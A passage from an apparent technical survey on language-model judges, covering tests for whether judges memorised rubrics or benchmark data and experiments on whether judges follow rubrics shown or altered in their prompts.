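Kappa is the lower estimate of contamination and p_o is the upper one. On 100 items from the AG News training portion, GPT-4 picked position A 29 times in step 1 and "none" 71 times. It then picked the originals 88 times when they were in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D. Because GPT-4 never picked position B in step 1, p_e for that position is zero and both estimates are 88%.

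To measure the error rates, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too recent to be in the models' original training data. They then quizzed the models in three rounds of 100 items, with all of the items coming from the fine-tuning data in one round, none in another, and half in the third. The last column of the table is derived from the recall and precision they report for the half-and-half round.

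| Model and dataset | Trained items recovered by continuation | Trained items picked in the quiz | Picks when no item was trained on | False picks among the untrained half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 1% | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 1% | 70% | 5% | 26% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 1% | 85% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 0% | 74% | 2% | 20% |

The continuation test detected almost none of the items, although the models had certainly trained on them. The quiz detected most of them. When half the items were ones the model had trained on, the quiz estimated contamination at 47 to 49%. That estimate was close to the true 50% partly by luck, because the trained items it missed nearly cancelled out the untrained items it wrongly counted. The quiz is better at estimating how much of a dataset a model has trained on than at showing that it trained on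 a particular item. The models also took the quiz after fine-tuning on exactly this material. Text from early in pretraining, followed by trillions of other tokens, would probably be harder to recognise.

The quiz also depends on good rewrites. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual benchmark, used a version of the quiz on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and got very different contamination estimates for different languages of the same dataset, possibly because the models wrote poor rewrites in some languages. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) later applied the quiz to a dataset of tax-law cases in *Reasoners or Translators?*, using rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made the lower estimate more cautious by taking the smallest kappa from any position.

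### Why a model's own claim is weak evidence

Simply asking the judge whether it knows the guideline doesn't work, as the first step of the quiz shows. The options were rewrites that GPT-4 had itself produced for the test, without the original, and the prompt told GPT-4 to choose "none" if it didn't know the answer. It still picked a rewrite in 29 of 100 questions.

Asking for the text outright is also unreliable. Sainz and colleagues proposed asking a chatbot for the first items of a dataset and treating the dataset as suspicious if the chatbot described its format but gave no items. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried this on GPT-4, the method flagged all 14 dataset portions as suspicious, including those where the experts had found no sign of memorisation. They think safety filters against reproducing copyrighted text probably caused this, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the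 text.

A judge model's statement that it knows Google's rater guidelines does not show that it has memorised them, because its training data may have included only news articles about them. A convincing summary is not enough either, since much of such a manual is general advice that a model could produce without having been trained on it. The output is evidence of memorisation only if it includes a detail from the guidelines that is not in the prompt and that the model could not have guessed.

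### Tests that use token probabilities

If the tester can obtain token probabilities, the model doesn't have to write anything. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from its training data contains fewer. Their score, Min-K% probability, is the average log-probability of the most surprising tokens:

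Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), summed over the tokens x_i in E

where E is the k% of tokens in the text x to which the model gives the lowest probability. Shi and colleagues use k = 20. In a ten-token version of the library rule, E would contain two tokens. If a model that has never seen the rule gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is about −3.8. If a model that has trained on the rule gives them 0.3 and 0.4, the score is about −1.1. The tester decides that the text was in the training data if the score is above some threshold.

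The threshold is hard to set because a model can easily predict some texts it has never seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text for training text when the text consists of common words. Many rubrics are written in such words ("5 is excellent, 4 is good").

The ordering test of Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoids setting such a threshold. A dataset file lists its items in some order, and if that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. The tester computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and again in m random orders. The p-value is

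p = (number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model gives one of 99 shuffles a higher probability than the published order, p is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. A model that has not trained on the file would produce a p this low at most 2% of the time, whatever the texts are like. None of the other tests guarantees such a limit.

This version can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into r blocks of consecutive items and shuffle only within each block. For block i they compute

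s_i = (log-probability in the published order) − (average log-probability over the shuffles)

and use a t-test to see whether the average of the s_i is above zero. The p-value then holds only approximately, but far fewer shuffles are needed.

Oren and colleagues checked the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The method missed all three sets that occurred once in the training data, with p-values from 0.156 to 0.478. It detected all seven that occurred ten times or more, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a further experiment, it began to detect sets at around four copies. They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which they consider borderline because they ran so many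 tests.

A guideline rarely suits this test, because its order isn't arbitrary. Definitions come before exceptions and a score of 1 comes before a score of 2, so any competent model would assign a higher probability to the published order. The method could work on a long list of worked examples in random order, but the smallest set in the experiments had 500 items, more than most manuals contain.

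### How well these tests do on pretraining data

A membership test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their original study of the membership test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72, but their training texts were Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and their unseen texts were about events from 2023 or later. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later finding that a simple classifier, using only which words these articles contained and no language model, identified 94.7% of the older ones while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. Min-K% may therefore have been detecting the articles' dates rather than whether they were in the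 training data.

Wang and colleagues removed the difference in date by using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data and saved copies of each model during training. They took the copies saved at step 97,000 and compared texts the models had already seen with texts that came later in the training order. They ran six membership tests on five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. No AUC was significantly above 0.5, and Min-K% scored between 0.489 and 0.502.

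This agrees with an earlier study by Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, in which five tests stayed below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code. Duan, Suri and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers train models on an enormous corpus, mostly only once, so a single document leaves little trace. Second, text held out from training is rarely entirely new. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred somewhere in the training data.

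A test that required much more computation did somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 small models on random halves of a dataset, so that some models had seen any given text and others hadn't. They could then compare the tested model's loss on that text with the losses of both groups. With 128 such reference models and ordinary training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For one model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. If repetition has the same effect elsewhere, a widely copied guideline should be easier to detect than an average web page. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a membership test works on a text and whether a model can be made to recite it, so a negative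 result on one kind of test doesn't predict the result on the other.

The most recent evaluation, from October 2026, is *OLMo-Detect* by Shi, Xiang and colleagues. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public, and matches training texts to unseen ones in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. Two of the 18 tests tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, divides a text's loss by its size after ordinary file compression. Min-K% scored 0.57 on pretraining data and 0.75 on data from a later stage of training, mainly because the later data included curated mathematics problems, which are much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the training and unseen texts, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

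Membership tests may work better when they combine many passages. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these tests work on large models, but only on several documents at once. This is plausible because, if scores were independent and normally distributed, an AUC of 0.57 for single passages would rise to about 0.96 for averages over 100 passages. A long manual can supply 100 passages, though they wouldn't be independent. Averaging also magnifies any difference in style between the manual and the comparison texts.

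Most of these tests look for exact wording, so they lose power when the model has trained on a paraphrase. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training texts, the tests classed those texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. The loss was smaller in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), where paraphrasing the shortest passages lowered the AUC of Min-K% from 0.623 to 0.581, but the test was already weak on the original passages. The ordering test also misses paraphrases, because it works only if the model trained on a copy of the file itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists one method for paraphrased test items, which samples a model's answers many times but needs calibration for each use. Nearly all of these tests would fail to detect that a judge had learned a guideline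 from summaries and news reports.

### The August 2026 audit of essay judges

One study has run a test of this kind on a whole panel of judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays from two public collections. One consists of Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The other, ASAP, contains English essays from a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Because the models might have trained on these essays, Sunkavalli added a contamination audit and fixed its rules in advance:

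1. Take 50 real essays from each collection and 50 matching synthetic essays, generated after the end of every judge's training period. Use only essays of at least 220 words, so that enough text remains to compare.
2. Give each judge the first 150 words of an essay and have it continue at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks the likeliest token.
3. Measure the overlap with the real continuation by the longest common subsequence, adjusted for length.
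4. Flag a pair of judge and collection if the overlap on real essays is more than three standard deviations above the overlap on the synthetic ones.

The provider had withdrawn one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, before the audit. The audit covered the other 11 judges and two collections, and it flagged none of the 22 judge-collection pairs.

The audit tested for memorisation of the essays, but not of the rubrics or the human scores. Yet the grading prompts contained ENEM's five official criteria and guides based on ASAP's official scoring materials. The ENEM criteria probably have far more copies online than any one practice essay, so a judge could have memorised them and still pass the audit.

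Even for the essays, the result shows only that it is unlikely any of the 11 judges could recite a large share of either collection. The judges may still have trained on the essays. Sunkavalli calls continuation probes "weak detectors" and claims only an absence of detectable verbatim memorisation. In the quiz experiment, continuation recovered at most one in 100 items that the models had definitely trained on. At that rate, a judge that had trained on every essay would have a 61% chance of reciting none of 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The audit's measure is probably somewhat more sensitive because it also registers partial matches, but nobody knows by how much, because the audit had no positive control, such as a model known to have trained on the essays. The synthetic essays may also have raised the threshold, because if a language model wrote them, they may be easier for other models to continue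 than student prose.

### An illustration: probing for a guideline

The same method can be adapted to a guideline. In the example below, the manual and all results are invented. Suppose the library manual for grading book reviews came out in 2019, many other libraries have copied it, and someone wants to know whether a judge with a training cutoff in March 2026 has memorised it.

The tester picks 40 passages from the document before running any tests. Each has an opening of about 40 words and a continuation that contains at least one arbitrary detail, such as a seventeen-word minimum, a two-point deduction for giving away the ending, or the name of a made-up reviewer. A continuation like "A good review gives reasons for its opinions" is unsuitable because a model could write it without having seen the document.

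After the model's training cutoff, two people with experience of writing such manuals write 40 control passages for an imaginary companion manual and keep them offline. The passages match the originals in length, layout and topic, and include equally arbitrary details. The controls could still be harder to guess for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, the tester also runs both sets through an older model whose cutoff was before 2019, which should score about the same on both.

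**Comparing overlaps.** The judge continues all 80 passages at temperature 0. On the controls, the overlap averages 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the three-standard-deviation threshold is 0.22 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.46. Nine of the 40 manual passages and none of the controls exceed it. If the two sets were equivalent, all nine would come from the manual by chance about once in 850 tries. The older model shows no difference between the sets.

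Seven of the nine continuations contain the arbitrary detail, including "seventeen". The judge has therefore memorised parts of the manual, and its training data must have included the manual or texts that quote it. The result doesn't show that the judge remembers the other 31 passages, or that it grades by any of them. In the toxicity study, closer continuations didn't go with more accurate labels. If a 2025 edition had raised the minimum to twenty-five words, "seventeen" would also show that the judge remembers the older wording, though it might remember the newer wording too.

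If one manual passage and one control passage exceed the threshold, the result is negative. The judge may never have trained on the manual, its training data may have contained too few copies for it to memorise the text, or a filter may stop it from reciting. The tester can check for a filter by running the same probe on a text that almost certainly appeared many times in the training data, such as a common software licence. If the judge can't continue that text either, the test can't show whether it memorised the manual.

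A quiz can test whether a judge recognises details of a manual that it can't recite. Each question gives one rule in four versions that differ only in a detail (twelve, fifteen, seventeen or twenty words, for example), plus "none". Suppose the judge picks the true version in 22 of 40 questions, and picks the same position in 6 of 40 when the true version is missing. Correcting for that baseline gives κ = (0.55 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.47. People who have never read the manual should take the quiz too, in case the true rules are just the most plausible ones. If they do no better than chance, the judge has recognised the details from the manual.

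If the judge fails the quiz as well, it probably hasn't memorised the details in a form that these tests can detect. It might still have learned from a blog post that very short reviews count as incomplete, and mark them down, but this would show only in its grades.

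## Does a judge need to be shown the rubric?

A judge with a good general idea of fluent prose might grade fluency just as well without a definition of it. Researchers test this by having the judge grade the same items with different prompts, for instance one that asks it to rate "quality", one that names the criterion ("fluency"), and one with a full rubric that defines fluency and describes each score. They then compare each set of scores with human ratings. If agreement falls when the rubric is missing, the judge was using something in the rubric's text. If agreement stays the same, a remembered rubric is only one of several possible explanations.

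### The experiment of 2024

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on eight public datasets of texts with human ratings, including SummEval. The texts included news summaries, conversations, short stories and worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the datasets had 34 criteria in total. The full rubrics came from the datasets' annotation guidelines. No judge received a reference answer. Each judge scored every text 20 times, and the researchers correlated the average score with the human ratings.

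They also used some models' perplexity as a score. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. The model receives the task and the text but no instruction to grade, so no rubric can influence the result. The table gives the correlations with human ratings. A dash marks a setting with no reported result.

| Judge | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
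|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Prometheus-2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4-Turbo noticeably, but defining it and describing each score raised the correlation by only another 0.001. Across the six judges tested with all three prompts, the average correlation was 0.304 without the criterion, 0.341 with its name and 0.358 with the full rubric, so the name accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05 from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it.

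The effect of the full rubric varied widely between datasets. Compared with the criterion's name alone, it raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 and from 0.262 to 0.318 on two collections of short stories, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on the reasoning problems. On the other five datasets, the change was between −0.014 and +0.007. The stories had unusual criteria, such as surprise and empathy. Another was "logicality", which the rubric defined as how far the story obeys common sense. A judge given only the word could easily have looked for sound arguments instead.

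Some results for single criteria are less reliable. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.486 with the generic prompt to 0.928 with the full rubric, but the correlation for perplexity was exactly 1.000. A perfect correlation suggests that very few items had harmlessness ratings, so none of these figures deserves much weight.

On criteria about how well a text is written, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. No rubric could have influenced perplexity, so a judge's good agreement with human ratings on these criteria is little evidence that it follows its prompt. On the reasoning problems, perplexity's correlation was only 0.159.

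### Newer judges

All of these models are now long out of date, but two studies from 2025 used slightly newer ones and found larger effects. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used BiGGen-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with criteria that people wrote separately for each item. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591 when it had a reference answer, and from 0.638 to 0.487 when it didn't. The drop was about twice as large without a reference answer, probably because a good answer conveys much of what the criteria describe. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation fell by 0.086 with a reference answer and 0.235 without one. The criteria may have mattered more here than in the 2024 experiment because a judge can't work out from general knowledge what somebody wanted from one particular answer. Much of their text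 was still unnecessary, since describing only the lowest and highest scores worked as well as describing all five.

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) had four models grade 12,100 English-language exam essays with the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Three models agreed better with the experts when they had a rubric, but the short version was practically as good as the long one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse the more detail it got, because it gave higher marks. The prompt without a rubric still identified the essays as the work of second-language learners in a high-stakes exam, which indicated roughly which standard to apply.

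The closest repetition on current models is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), in which Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction and the scale. The longest added a description of every score, general principles, a step-by-step procedure and examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured agreement with human ratings by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for several raters and for graded scales.

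For sentiment, alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 whatever the prompt. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 to 0.941, largely because of one scale from −3 to 3. Judges with little guidance rated too high on that scale, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" instead of the midpoint. The longer prompt helped mainly by explaining the scale, though its examples may account for some of the gain. Memorised labels can't explain the high agreement reached without instructions, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff had a model write new sentences for the study and collected new human ratings.

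Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, removed prompt components more systematically. They reconstructed codebooks for 14 published political science studies, split each prompt into six components and ran all 64 combinations on seven open models, the newest from August 2025. Including the classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points, while including the definition of the concept raised it by about 0.6. The definitions may have added little because GPT-5.5 helped write them from the published articles, and other models might have applied similar definitions without being given them.

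### What a small effect can mean

Removing a rubric from the prompt doesn't stop a model from using a version it memorised in training. SummEval's definitions had been public for years before the 2024 experiment, so GPT-4-Turbo may have graded by the original rubric even when the prompt contained only the word "fluency". If that is the explanation, removing a rubric should have little effect when it was widely available before the training cutoff, and a larger effect for similar unpublished ones.

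The judge may instead share common sense with the people who wrote the rubric. A definition of fluency mostly puts into words what educated readers already think, and a model can learn that from ordinary writing. If so, removing an unpublished rubric should also make little difference, as long as its rules are conventional. This seems the best explanation for the result on sentiment.

A third possibility is that the judge makes little use of the rubric even when it has one. Removing the rubric would then make no difference, however odd its rules. There is some evidence that judges partly ignore rubrics. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that reversing the numbers attached to a rubric's levels, while keeping their descriptions, affected every judge's scores to some degree.

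These explanations have different consequences for anyone who wants to change the rubric. A judge that shares the rubric writers' common sense might follow a new rule well. A judge that ignores the rubric's text won't follow the new rule, and one that has memorised the old rubric may or may not.

The measured effect of showing the rubric can also be small because of the choice of test items. In the library manual from the earlier illustration, a review under seventeen words counts as incomplete. If 6 of 200 test reviews are that short, not knowing the rule can lower a judge's agreement by at most 3 percentage points. A test set of easy cases will also make almost any rubric look unnecessary, since Nakamura and colleagues found that prompt changes matter most for contested texts. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies with better human agreement, two randomly chosen versions of the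 prompt gave different labels 4% of the time on texts where all three human coders agreed, and 17% of the time where they didn't.

A judge's verdicts can change while its agreement with humans stays the same. If removing the rubric corrects ten labels and spoils ten others, agreement doesn't change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw something similar when their judges marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Detailed instructions hardly changed accuracy, but they made the judges stricter. Wrong answers marked as right made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long one. Researchers who remove a rubric should therefore also compare the judge's verdicts with and without it.

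In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) give a clear example of judges using a rubric's text without agreeing more with human raters. They had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, grade with benchmark rubrics, and found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. A model then rewrote those clauses without access to any human labels. On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. Editing the same number of other clauses produced little of the gain in alpha, so the judges must have been responding to the clarified wording. On two other benchmarks, one of medical conversations and one of chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

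### Whether judges keep named criteria apart

A judge given a rubric with five criteria is supposed to make five separate judgments. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether models do this by damaging texts in controlled ways. They first sorted the overlapping criteria from earlier research into 11 clearly defined aspects of quality, because unclear definitions might themselves have confused the judges. Then they designed 18 kinds of damage, each aimed at a particular aspect, and had people check the effects. If a change harms only grammar, for example, the score for grammar should fall and the score for relevance should not. The models they tested still confused the criteria, so a judge can have the right definition in its prompt and give a score that reflects something else.

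More recent work supports this. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the answer is the same. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the internal activations of 25 small open models as they scored English exam essays. For each criterion, they compared the activations for good essays with those for versions damaged on that criterion, and took the average difference as a direction. In the longer writing tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct. But when the researchers shifted a model's activations along these directions, the "grammar" direction changed the score of an essay with bad grammar hardly more than the "vocabulary" direction did. The advantage of the matching direction was about 2%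 of the effect. These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so ordinary judges may separate criteria better. The pattern resembles the halo effect in human raters, whose overall impression of an essay influences their mark on each criterion.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked how much of a judge's overall verdict its own scores on the stated criteria explain. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, and had four judges compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. For each comparison i, they modelled the overall verdict o_i from the five criterion scores f_i1 to f_i5:

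o_i = β_0 + β_1·f_i1 + … + β_5·f_i5 + ε_i

The share of the variation in verdicts that the scores explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²

where ô_i is the verdict the model predicts and ō is the average verdict. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever explained more.

The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 52% for the open model QwQ-32B with reasoning on (about 60% with it off). For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning on and 87–91% with it off. The criteria also overlapped heavily, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs.

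Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't faithfully apply their rubrics, but part of the unexplained variance in the verdicts may have other causes. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's field. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in a mathematics question and to style in a poem would be following these instructions, but a formula with fixed weights would fit its verdicts badly. The software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a verdict, which adds noise. Conversely, a judge could get a perfect R² of 1 without applying the rubric, by forming one overall impression and copying it into all five scores.

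Many rubrics don't settle the overall verdict because they list criteria such as safety and conciseness without saying which takes priority when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can agree with a human in such cases even though the rubric favours neither answer. In one of its tests, a judge was supposed to prefer an answer only if it was better on at least one of five criteria and worse on none, and to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted. Judges without a reasoning mode made up a majority rule and picked a winner anyway. Agreement in such cases reflects a preference that judge and human share, which could come from memory, training on human preferences or common sense.

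### Tasks in which written rules make a difference

A rubric should matter most when sensible people would grade differently without it. Safety is a good example, because reasonable people disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse. *RubricBench* (2026) compared judges using no rubric, a self-written rubric, or a human-written one. Self-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 19 for a DeepSeek model, but the best of these set-ups stayed below 60%. With human rubrics, the DeepSeek model reached about 85%. On safety, accuracy rose from 25–30% to over 90%, because the human rubrics stated when a refusal was correct. A self-written rubric roughly expresses the judge's prior, which in this case was far from the standard people wanted.

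Nakamura and colleagues used 100 texts that three human coders had labelled for a study of how policymakers discuss an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the coders was low, with an alpha of only about 0.27. The coders then wrote a clearer codebook, with explicit rules on what to include and exclude and how to treat mixed cases, and labelled the same texts again. Their alpha rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the coders, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64.

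This is strong evidence that written rules can help, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The coders had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so their improvement may be partly due to practice. The models had no such practice, but their agreement with the coders could have risen even if their labels had stayed the same, because no judge can agree closely with three people who contradict one another, and the coders had become more consistent.

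Specialised conventions are another case. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, had GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models mark the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. A label counted as correct only if it covered exactly the same characters as the human label. Common sense is little help in deciding whether "breast and ovarian cancer" is one mention or two, or whether a disease name counts when it only describes a gene, so an annotator has to know the rules. Putting the official guidelines in the prompt improved the annotations. The collections of abstracts date from 2014 to 2022, so the models may well have trained on the guidelines, but if they did, they still benefited from having them in the prompt.

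Kim and colleagues then had a model revise the guidelines after comparing its annotations with the correct ones in ten documents, and this helped further. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that adding examples and background information generally brought judges closer to human raters in essay scoring. On one set of essays, these additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on the quality of ideas from 0.474 to 0.552 (Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same items). The same additions slightly lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on organisation, from 0.547 to 0.529.

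Longer rules also require a model that can apply them. In the study of adversaries' domestic politics, two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with the coders under the clearer codebook than under the vague one. Kim and colleagues left small local models out of their main experiments because these models didn't reliably follow the revised guidelines in pilot runs.

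## What does a judge do when the rubric in the prompt contradicts what it learned?

Changing the rubric in the prompt reveals more about which standard a judge applies than removing it does. A judge that has memorised the rubric can apply it whether or not it is in the prompt, so removing it can't settle the question. A counterfactual guideline is a rubric changed so that following the prompt and following what the judge learned lead to different verdicts.

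The library manual from the earlier illustration counts a review under seventeen words as incomplete. Suppose a judge that has learned this rule grades a twenty-word review that mentions a bicycle. Under the manual, the review is complete. The table lists five changes to the guideline in the prompt and, for each, the verdict to expect from a judge that follows the prompt and from one that follows its prior.

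| Change to the guideline | Follows the prompt | Follows its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Altered rule: the minimum is now twenty-five words | incomplete | complete |
| Swapped definitions: "complete" and "incomplete" trade definitions | incomplete | complete |
| Neutral or invented names: "A" replaces "complete" and "B" replaces "incomplete" | A | no familiar name to fall back on |
| Reordered entries: the definition of "incomplete" now comes first | complete | complete |
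| Absurd rule: a review is incomplete if it mentions a bicycle, otherwise complete | incomplete | complete |

Of these, only the altered rule resembles what evaluators do in practice, when they revise a guideline or write their own. Swapped definitions put every item in conflict, so a small sample is enough. Neutral names remove the conflict. If a judge does much better with neutral names than with swapped definitions, it can apply the definitions, and the familiar names interfered. Reordering doesn't change the substance, so any verdict that changes with it is noise. The absurd rule controls for a general inability to apply unfamiliar instructions. If a judge follows it but not the altered rule, the prior is a likelier cause of the failure.

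### Flip rate, adherence and a judge that scores 90%

Let s be the original guideline, s′ the counterfactual one, and f(x_i | s) the judge's verdict on item x_i under s. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change:

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1{f(x_i | s′) ≠ f(x_i | s)}

Here N is the number of items, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it isn't. The flip rate doesn't depend on whether the right verdicts changed. To find that out, the tester needs the correct label of each item under the original guideline, y_i, and under the new one, y′_i. Let D be the set of items for which the two differ. Then

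adherence = (1/|D|) · Σ 1{f(x_i | s′) = y′_i}, summed over the items in D

Ordinary accuracy can hide very low adherence. Suppose a new rule changes the correct label of 150 items out of 1,000. A judge changes its verdict on only 50 of these and makes no other mistakes. It is right on 850 + 50 = 900 items, so it scores 90%, yet it follows the new rule on just a third of the items that test it. For a judge that makes no mistakes outside D, with d as the share of items in D,

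accuracy = 1 − d · (1 − adherence) = 1 − 0.15 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.90

A judge that ignored the new rule completely would still score 85%.

The problem is visible in the flip rate in this example, because it is 5% when it should be 15%. But a judge that changed 50 verdicts outside D and none inside it would have the same flip rate, with an adherence of zero and an accuracy of 80%.

### The first tests

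In an early test of this kind, Fonseca and Cohen (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, had six models classify sentences from two sources. The models sorted 500 sentences from chemistry papers into categories such as background, method and result, and 540 sentences from company reports by the kind of capital they discussed (financial, human, natural and so on). Annotators hired for the study labelled the company reports from scratch, so no model could have memorised those labels.

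For the counterfactual version, Fonseca and Cohen gave each category name the definition of another category but still scored against the original labels. A model that follows the new definitions should then score worse. Llama 2 7B and 13B scored about the same as before, so they were evidently still sorting by name. Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored lower. Falcon 180B behaved like the small models, so size alone wasn't enough. As more definitions were swapped, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the chemistry sentences fell (a correlation of −0.73), while that of Llama 2 7B hardly responded (−0.10).

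A falling score is ambiguous, since a confused model would also score lower. Fonseca and Cohen therefore also measured how often GPT-3.5 followed each particular swap. When the definition of natural capital was labelled "manufactured", GPT-3.5 gave that label to about 90% of the sentences that fitted the definition, but when the definition of a result was labelled "conclusion", it did so for about 7%. Adherence can thus depend heavily on which two categories the tester swaps.

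The largest models did roughly as well with invented label names such as "Snizzlewump" as with the real ones, provided the prompt defined them. Without definitions the task was impossible. GPT-3.5 then refused to label more than half of the sentences, while the open models always picked one of the nonsense words.

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) presents seven tests for social-science codebooks. Four need no human labels and check whether a model returns only valid labels, can label a definition or an example copied from the codebook, and gives the same answers when the entries change order. The other three replace the label names with neutral ones, swap the label names, and add a rule about elephants.

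In the elephant test, Halterman and Keith add a note to the codebook saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and add a sentence in support of elephants to the document. The correct label changes only if both additions are present. To pass, a model must label all four combinations correctly (both additions, neither, or either one alone), so it can't pass by ignoring the note or by reacting to the word "elephant" wherever it occurs.

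They ran these three tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using reports of political violence in Pakistan. Both models did poorly on the elephant rule, and neutral or swapped names made their labels less accurate. In another dataset, of party manifestos, the codebook explicitly excludes education from the category for statements in favour of welfare, yet Mistral chose that category for a sentence that supported more money for education. The model seems to have relied on a prior from ordinary usage, in which education and welfare belong together.

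### Swapped definitions in political science

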